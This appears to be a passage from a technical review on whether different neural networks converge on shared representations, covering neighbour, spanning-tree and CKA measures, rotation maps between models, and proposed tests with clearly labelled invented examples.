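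Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the five-point example, the first network's tree has the links A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, and the second has A–B, B–E, C–D and D–E. The trees share three of their four links, so the overlap is 0.75.

To require agreement on distances, You and colleagues divide each network's distances by their 90th percentile and give each shared link or neighbour the weight

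w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t),

where D_X and D_Y are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and t is the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, w is 0.91 at t = 1 but only 0.39 at t = 0.1.

All 204 pairs of image and language models scored above chance when compared on neighbours and on spanning trees, and both scores generally rose with model size. Requiring distances to agree lowered both scores by similar amounts.

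| Tolerance t | Neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A typical mismatch of only about 17% between distances could account for the steep fall across the whole column. If the log-ratios in the formula followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, the retained shares would be 86%, 38% and 6%, almost exactly the neighbour results. This is a rough estimate, because the published scores are calibrated maxima over layers. Even a 17% mismatch may be large in a high-dimensional space, where most distances are similar to begin with.

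You et al. expected the scores to fall and gave more weight to the trend with model size, which flattened as the tolerance tightened. They conclude that relations converge both locally and globally, while distances converge much less. They found the same pattern with another definition of distance and in comparisons of video and text models. Local and global scores differed mainly under strict tolerances. At t = 0.001, all 204 image–language pairs scored above chance on neighbours, but only 85.3% did on spanning trees. At t = 0.0001, the shares were 89.7% and 40.2%.

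### Ordering the criteria by strength

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argued that these studies disagree partly because they apply criteria of different strength. Equal distances imply the same ordering of all distances, which implies the same neighbours and the same spanning tree, but none of these implications works in reverse. Neighbours and spanning trees do not determine each other. The Platonic hypothesis predicts equal distances, the strongest criterion, but its main evidence concerns neighbours, one of the weakest.

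Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse on larger sets to a change of scale. With k fixed, adding images brings the k nearest neighbours closer, so the score measures agreement on finer distinctions. Using k = 10 and sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs, they found that each doubling of the set lowered the score by about 33% for image–language pairs, 14% for pairs of image models and less than 1% for copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. A score at chance would have halved with each doubling. This explains why the studies got different numbers, but image and language models still disagree on fine distinctions.

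The spanning-tree result is also less global than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the five-point example, all three shared links are of this kind. The fourth link, which joins the two groups, differs between the networks. In the pretrained models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. Links that did not join nearest neighbours matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

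Their main objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis concerns calibration. The chance level of CKA at a given pair of layers is

√(p_X p_Y) / (n − 1),

where p_X and p_Y are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the activations vary. After a search over layers, τ lies close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which need not be the pair with the highest true score. If the best CKA rises from 0.30 to 0.34 between a small and a large model while τ rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.18.

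The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over image models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than τ. A version of CKA whose chance level is always zero kept its trend in every family, and calibrated CKA at layers fixed in advance kept at least the sign of its trend. Shi and colleagues therefore consider global convergence an open question.

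Their evidence is also limited because they tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a reliable trend. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum reversed the trend, which they had not predicted. Preprocessing also reversed the BLOOMZ trends at a fixed middle layer. When they clipped extreme activation values, as Huh and colleagues had done, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Even the neighbour trend, which had remained after calibration, therefore depends on preprocessing.

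### What each criterion implies about the map

The criteria in this dispute correspond to different classes of map.

| Exact agreement on | Maps that remain possible |
|---|---|
| all distances | a rotation or reflection, with a shift |
| all distances up to one overall factor (CKA of 1) | the same, with uniform scaling |
| linear spans (canonical correlations of 1) | any invertible linear map, with a shift |
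| each input's nearest neighbours | many nonlinear maps, but only some linear ones |

For image and language models, the evidence does not support a close orthogonal map of the whole space, because the distances within the two spaces differ too much. Shi and colleagues found little sign that a uniform distortion of distances explains this difference. After they fitted a straight line between the two networks' squared distances, allowing any increasing curve instead explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy.

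A coarser orthogonal map may still exist. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Schnaus and colleagues that fits one orthogonal map between image and text representations without known pairs. On average, 15% of the candidates ranked ahead of the correct match, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from matched images and captions. This result and the agreement on three leading directions suggest a rotation that works only for broad distinctions.

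An invertible linear map can relate two networks even when they disagree on nearest neighbours. In the earlier example, four photographs lay at (−2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the nearest neighbour of the large dog was the small dog. If a second network divides the horizontal coordinate by four, the large dog's nearest neighbour becomes the large truck. The other photographs' nearest neighbours change in the same way, so the neighbour score at k = 1 is 0. Canonical correlations would still detect the linear relation. Gröger and colleagues found that a version of this measure restricted to leading components also lost its trend with model size after calibration, but that result does not show how well linear maps fit.

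Larger evaluation sets can help test whether any smooth invertible map, linear or not, relates two networks' representations. Over a small region, such a map is almost linear and turns a ball of neighbours into an ellipsoid. The share of neighbours it preserves depends on the ellipsoid's shape, not its size, so the score should level off as more images make the ball smaller. Shi and colleagues conjecture this levelling off but have not proved it. Scores between the copies of Pythia-410M do level off, which is consistent with either a linear or a nonlinear map. Scores between image and language models keep falling, which suggests that one network often separates inputs that the other places close together. If the captions omit what distinguishes the photographs, no map could fully correct this mismatch.

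Training can also determine whether a linear relation between representations is close to a rotation. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders. The decoder can undo any invertible linear transform of the representation, so the best solutions on the same data are all related by such transforms. With ordinary gradient descent, neither distances nor neighbours matched closely in any of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, both matched reliably from 4,096 samples upwards. More data alone therefore does not necessarily bring a linear relation close to a rotation.

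The training objective can also matter. In a small theoretical model, Shi and colleagues proved that two contrastive losses order distances the same way but produce different distances. Trained image networks did not follow this prediction, as all 64 pairs trained with the two losses differed even in which inputs were neighbours. The idealised argument for convergence covers only one kind of contrastive learner, so it gives little reason to expect a rotation to relate the representations of networks trained with different objectives.

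### From similar representations to one reality

Even if representations did converge, that would not show that they were converging on the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, July 2026) bases this objection on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental representation. An internal state might become active when a dog is present, but also when a horse appears in poor light. The correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, dogs and poorly lit horses, or a certain pattern of light. Even if two networks shared this state and its relations to every other state, what it represents would still be undetermined.

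Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis has a weaker reading, that models converge to a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. They object to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Koepke and colleagues point out that overlapping internet data could also make models similar, and this overlap would make them share errors as readily as truths.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they cannot converge to the proposed endpoint, the probability distribution over events, because that distribution is not a representation. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the idealised argument does specify a representation whose dot products equal pointwise mutual information up to a constant.

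Landau and Keren suggest that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. On that view, similarity scores need to be combined with evidence about which later components read a state and how it contributes to success or failure on a task. Two networks could then have identical distances between activations at one layer and still represent different things, if their later layers use those activations differently.

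## Tests that separate a structured operator from a linear fit

An unrestricted regression only predicts one network's activations from another's, on inputs like those used to fit it. The claim that a structured operator relates two feature spaces also has implications for third networks, other layers and altered activations. Researchers can test at least five of these implications with existing methods.

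The running example uses ten imaginary language models, A to J, trained separately, each with a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The hypothesis is that a rotation and one overall scale factor relate the streams of any two models. All figures for these models are invented.

### Restriction: a narrower class of maps

If a rotation relates A to B, a linear map fitted without that constraint should predict no better when data are plentiful and worse when they are scarce. To test this, we fit a rotation and a ridge regression on increasing numbers of paired inputs and score both on new ones. In the invented example, 2,000 inputs give a held-out R² of 0.62 for the rotation and 0.52 for ridge, and with 100,000 inputs both reach 0.70. After we shuffle the pairs, neither map predicts anything. If ridge had instead reached 0.85 with 100,000 inputs while the rotation stayed at 0.70, the hypothesis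 would be wrong, because the relation would include stretching that no rotation can reproduce.

The large-sample result matters more than the small-sample one, because with little data a rotation can outperform a general linear map even if the true relation is not quite a rotation. With noiseless data, either kind of map needs about 1,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions. The rotation's advantage on small samples comes from noise, because a rotation cannot stretch a poorly measured direction.

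Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, show how large this advantage can be. They took the change τ that fine-tuning made to a layer's weights in one CLIP image encoder and carried it into a wider encoder with different pretraining data. The rule is

τ_B = T_out τ_A T_inᵀ,

where T_in and T_out are length-preserving maps fitted to the layer's inputs and outputs. With 32 images for fitting, the transported changes raised average accuracy on eight tasks by 5.8 percentage points. Unrestricted maps from a pseudo-inverse lowered it by 16.4 points, or by 1.1 with a penalty on their size. With 160 images, the three results were +7.9, −2.0 and +1.5. The main comparison stops there, so it doesn't show whether unrestricted maps would eventually catch up.

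With more data, rotations seem to perform almost as well as freer maps. In Murphy and Brostow's language-model tests, rotations achieved 92% of the steering score of unrestricted linear maps. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) matched translated sentences across ten text encoders, each built for a different language. Rotations found the right translation 43% of the time, compared with 49% for linear maps that could also stretch directions.

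### Composition: a loop of three models

Every pair of networks in a group can share a feature even when no feature is common to all of them. Suppose network A encodes whether a text is French and whether it is a question, B encodes French and politeness, and C encodes politeness and questions. Each pair shares one feature, so each regression explains half the variance. But the map from A to B keeps only French, and the map from B to C discards it. Composing the two maps therefore carries nothing from A to C, although both encode whether the text is a question.

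To detect this, we separately fit maps from A to B, B to C and C to A, apply them in turn, and compare the result with the starting activation.

Regression maps can fail this test even when all three models hold noisy copies of the same feature, because least squares shrinks predictions towards the mean when the match is imperfect. Suppose the feature has the same variance in all three models and a correlation of 0.9 between any two. Each map then has a slope of 0.9, so after three steps the signal has 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 of its original strength. For regression maps, comparing directions is therefore better than comparing lengths. Rotations preserve length, so only errors of direction build up.

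Maps can also pass without any shared structure, in three ways:

- Procrustes maps between two models, fitted on the same pairs, are exact inverses. Swapping the models turns Q = UVᵀ into VUᵀ, so a two-model loop tests nothing.
- If every map goes through one reference space, the loop is Q_AQ_Bᵀ · Q_BQ_Cᵀ · Q_CQ_Aᵀ, which is the identity whatever the rotations are.
- With 1,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, least squares fits even noise exactly. If all three maps use the same inputs, the loop is X_A⁻¹X_B · X_B⁻¹X_C · X_C⁻¹X_A, again the identity.

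Each map therefore needs its own inputs. In the invented example, three rotations are each fitted on a different set of 20,000 inputs. After passing through all three, activations have an average cosine of 0.95 with their starting values. Shuffling the pairs gives about 0. A loop between A and B alone, also with separate inputs for each map, scores 0.99, so sampling error explains only part of the shortfall from 1. A three-model score of 0.3 would mean that the models match mostly in pairs and have little in common as a group.

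In *C²M³*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) used Git Re-Basin, an earlier method that reorders neurons, to map the weights of one image classifier to a second, then to a third, and back to the first. The returned weights were about 41 units from the originals and lay in a different low-loss region. This mismatch may come more from the method than from the networks. Git Re-Basin matches layers one at a time in random order, and the accuracy of blended networks varied by up to 10 percentage points depending on that order.

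When Crisostomi and colleagues sent all the reorderings through a common space, the error was 0.0 by construction. This constraint did not visibly make the matches worse, since averages of five networks in the common space were generally at least as accurate as those from the earlier method. However, the new method also optimised all layers together, which may have offset any harm from the constraint. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the same construction works with rotations.

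*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* has a better test of rotations. For several triples of image–text models on three datasets, mapping from model A to model C through model B worked almost as well as mapping directly, and sometimes better. The paper also tests loops from one model to another and back. Rotations fitted on the same pairs would close these loops by construction, so the paper fits each rotation on its own random sample of 95% of the training pairs. But two such samples share about 90% of all pairs, so a near-perfect return was still almost guaranteed.

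### Economy: one space for ten models and an eleventh

Ten models form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so fitting a separate regression for each pair requires 90 maps. A common space requires 20, one into it and one out of it for each model. If the maps are rotations, these numbers fall to 45 and 10, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

The saving means little if the common space is very large. With 10,000 dimensions, it could store each of the ten models separately. The space should therefore be about as wide as a single model, and it should help predict a model that was not used to build it.

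Suppose we freeze the space and add an eleventh model, K, using only inputs paired with A. We then translate K's activations into those of B to J without further fitting. In the invented example, this gives an average R² of 0.65, compared with 0.68 for nine maps fitted directly from K to those models. An untrained network added in the same way scores 0.12. A score of 0.30 for K would be evidence against a common space, because the direct maps would be capturing relations that the space misses.

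Achara and colleagues built a common space by averaging the rotated activations of all the models, refitting each model's rotation to the average, and repeating. For the ten language-specific encoders, translation through this space was 43.3% accurate, compared with 43.0% for separately fitted rotations, so requiring consistency evidently did not reduce accuracy. For one pair of image networks with a poor direct map, translation through the common space improved as more models were added.

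Another test started with ten image networks and added ten more, one at a time, leaving the earlier rotations fixed. Probes moved between networks were on average only 0.002 less accurate than when the shared space was refitted from scratch. This is the largest published test of its kind, but some of the networks are different sizes or versions of the same model, which probably made them easier to add.

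Kim and colleagues left out each of their five language models in turn and attached it to the space built from the other four. Activations still retrieved the right text at least 99.6% of the time. The share of variance preserved after mapping activations into the space and back fell slightly, for example from 0.989 to 0.968 for Llama. Ten further checkpoints could also be attached, but all came from the four model families used to build the space. All five main models had already passed the screen for linear compatibility, so these results are little evidence of whether an arbitrary new model could be attached.

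Again, retrieval can be accurate even when the fit is loose. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* fitted one rotation for each of 21 image classifiers. Across models, the nearest of 5,000 new images was the correct one 64% to 87% of the time, compared with 0.02% for guessing. But the average correlation between matching coordinates was only 0.35 to 0.53. The alignment was also best for small groups or groups of similar models, which suggests a single space fits less well as the collection becomes more varied.

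### Reach: new data and other layers

If the operator describes the networks and not just the sample, it should also work on inputs and layers it was not fitted to. We could fit a rotation from network A to network B on encyclopaedia articles at layer 10, then apply it unchanged to computer code and to layer 20. We would compare its score with that of a map refitted on the new activations, which is the best achievable, and with that of a ridge map fitted on the original activations, which is what we would expect from regression alone.

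In the invented example, the rotation scores 0.58 on code, the refitted map 0.66 and the old ridge map 0.35. At layer 20 the rotation scores 0.55, and a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs scores zero. If the original rotation had also scored close to zero at layer 20, each layer might still have a good map, but no single operator for the residual stream. The test needs layers that are far apart, and it should score what each block adds to the stream.

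Some failures to generalize beyond the data used to fit the map will result from a narrow sample rather than a difference between the networks, because the data don't determine the map along directions in which they didn't vary.

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* reports that rotations fitted on pet photographs also worked on Caltech-101, a collection of general objects, and vice versa. The researchers recalculated each model's average activation on the new data, so only the rotation had to transfer. Maps fitted on class names also worked on images, though less well than maps fitted on images. This may be because a few dozen to a hundred names span far fewer directions than thousands of photographs do.

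The closest evidence across layers comes from Li and Shen's weight blending, where a single rotation for the whole residual stream worked only when they tuned it on the blended weights.

### Intervention: changing activations and predicting the effect

Suppose adding a direction v to A's activations makes A answer in French. If T translates activations from A to B, adding the translated direction to B's activations should make B answer in French too, and we should be able to predict how strongly from B's response to its own French direction.

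The minimum control is to replace the real change with one of equal length in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance changes a model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes this control for steering within one model. It draws the random directions in 2,048 dimensions, where they are almost perpendicular to the direction of interest.

Random directions are an easy control to beat because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a random one may barely affect anything the later layers use. Murphy and Brostow therefore added a harder control, a rotation fitted to shuffled word pairs. It still sends directions into the part of the space that the receiving model uses, but to the wrong places.

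In the invented example, B answers in French 2% of the time without intervention, 70% with its own French direction, and 61% with the direction translated from A. A random direction of the same length gives 2%, and the shuffled rotation gives 5%. If the translated direction did no better than the shuffled rotation, that would refute the claim for this feature, however well T predicted ordinary activations.

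Murphy and Brostow also carried such directions from language models to image models. In one case, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B. Adding it to a photograph of a dog made the model report an elephant. Such changes affected only the part of the image where they were added.

Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which could have created the correspondence. For a stricter test, Murphy and Brostow used nineteen ImageNet classifiers that had never processed text. They fitted rotations on nearly 600 class names and tested them on 120 others. A word's translated direction raised the score of the matching class above almost all others, and directions from the classifiers also steered the language models' word predictions.

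Rinaldi and colleagues ran a similar control for changes to weights. They sent a random change through the same fitted maps as the real one, and it raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the real change. Fine-tuning the receiving model directly raised accuracy by 31.6 points, so the transported change had the right kind of effect but a much weaker one.

### When many operators pass

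Methods that match networks by their eigenvalues, as functional maps partly do, leave nearly tied directions free to mix. The commuting condition has a similar weakness. If T satisfies Tf = gT, and S is an invertible map that commutes with f, then

TSf = TfS = gTS,

so TS also satisfies the condition.

Paired inputs remove much of this ambiguity because they show which activations correspond, but they can't remove it where the networks share nothing. If A and B share only 100 of their 1,000 dimensions, every rotation that agrees on those 100 fits equally well. The other 900 dimensions leave 900 × 899/2 = 404,550 free parameters, about 81% of the 499,500 that specify a rotation. Rinaldi and colleagues have the same problem when their sample of activations doesn't span the space. Requiring maps to preserve lengths prevents extreme solutions, but it doesn't make the unobserved part of the map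 meaningful.

The claim should therefore be about a class of operators. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* defines two representations as equivalent if some transformation from a chosen group approximately relates them. The axes of a common space are also arbitrary, because rotating the space along with every map into it leaves all the translations unchanged. Interpreting an axis as a feature therefore requires further evidence.

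We can find out which part of an operator the data determine by fitting it twice on separate inputs. In the invented example, the two fits map A's leading 100 directions to almost the same directions in B, with an average cosine of 0.98. For the last 500 directions, the average is 0.10. This supports a correspondence between 100-dimensional subspaces of A and B, which can be tested only with steering vectors that lie mostly within A's subspace.

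### Published tests

No study appears to have run all five tests on the same set of networks. No one seems to have tested a loop of three language models with maps fitted separately on different text either, although this would take few resources.

| Test | Study | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Rinaldi and colleagues | one pair of image encoders, eight tasks | length-preserving maps beat unrestricted ones with 32 to 160 images |
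| Restriction | Murphy and Brostow | 56 ordered pairs of language models | rotations kept 92% of the unrestricted score |
| Composition | Crisostomi and colleagues | three image classifiers | separately fitted reorderings did not return to the start |
| Composition | *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* | triples of image–text models, three datasets | composed rotations nearly matched direct ones |
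| Economy | Achara and colleagues | ten image networks, then ten more | within 0.002 of a full refit |
| Economy | Kim and colleagues | five screened language models, each left out in turn | at least 99.6% correct retrieval |
| Reach, new data | *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* | pairs of image–text models, two datasets | rotations transferred after recentring |
| Reach, other layers | Li and Shen | pairs of language models, up to 7 billion parameters | one rotation worked only when tuned on the blends |
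| Intervention | Murphy and Brostow | language models and 19 image classifiers | translated directions steered the receiving models |
| Intervention | Zhang and Xin | one pair of language models, 396 questions | replacing activations with translated ones failed |
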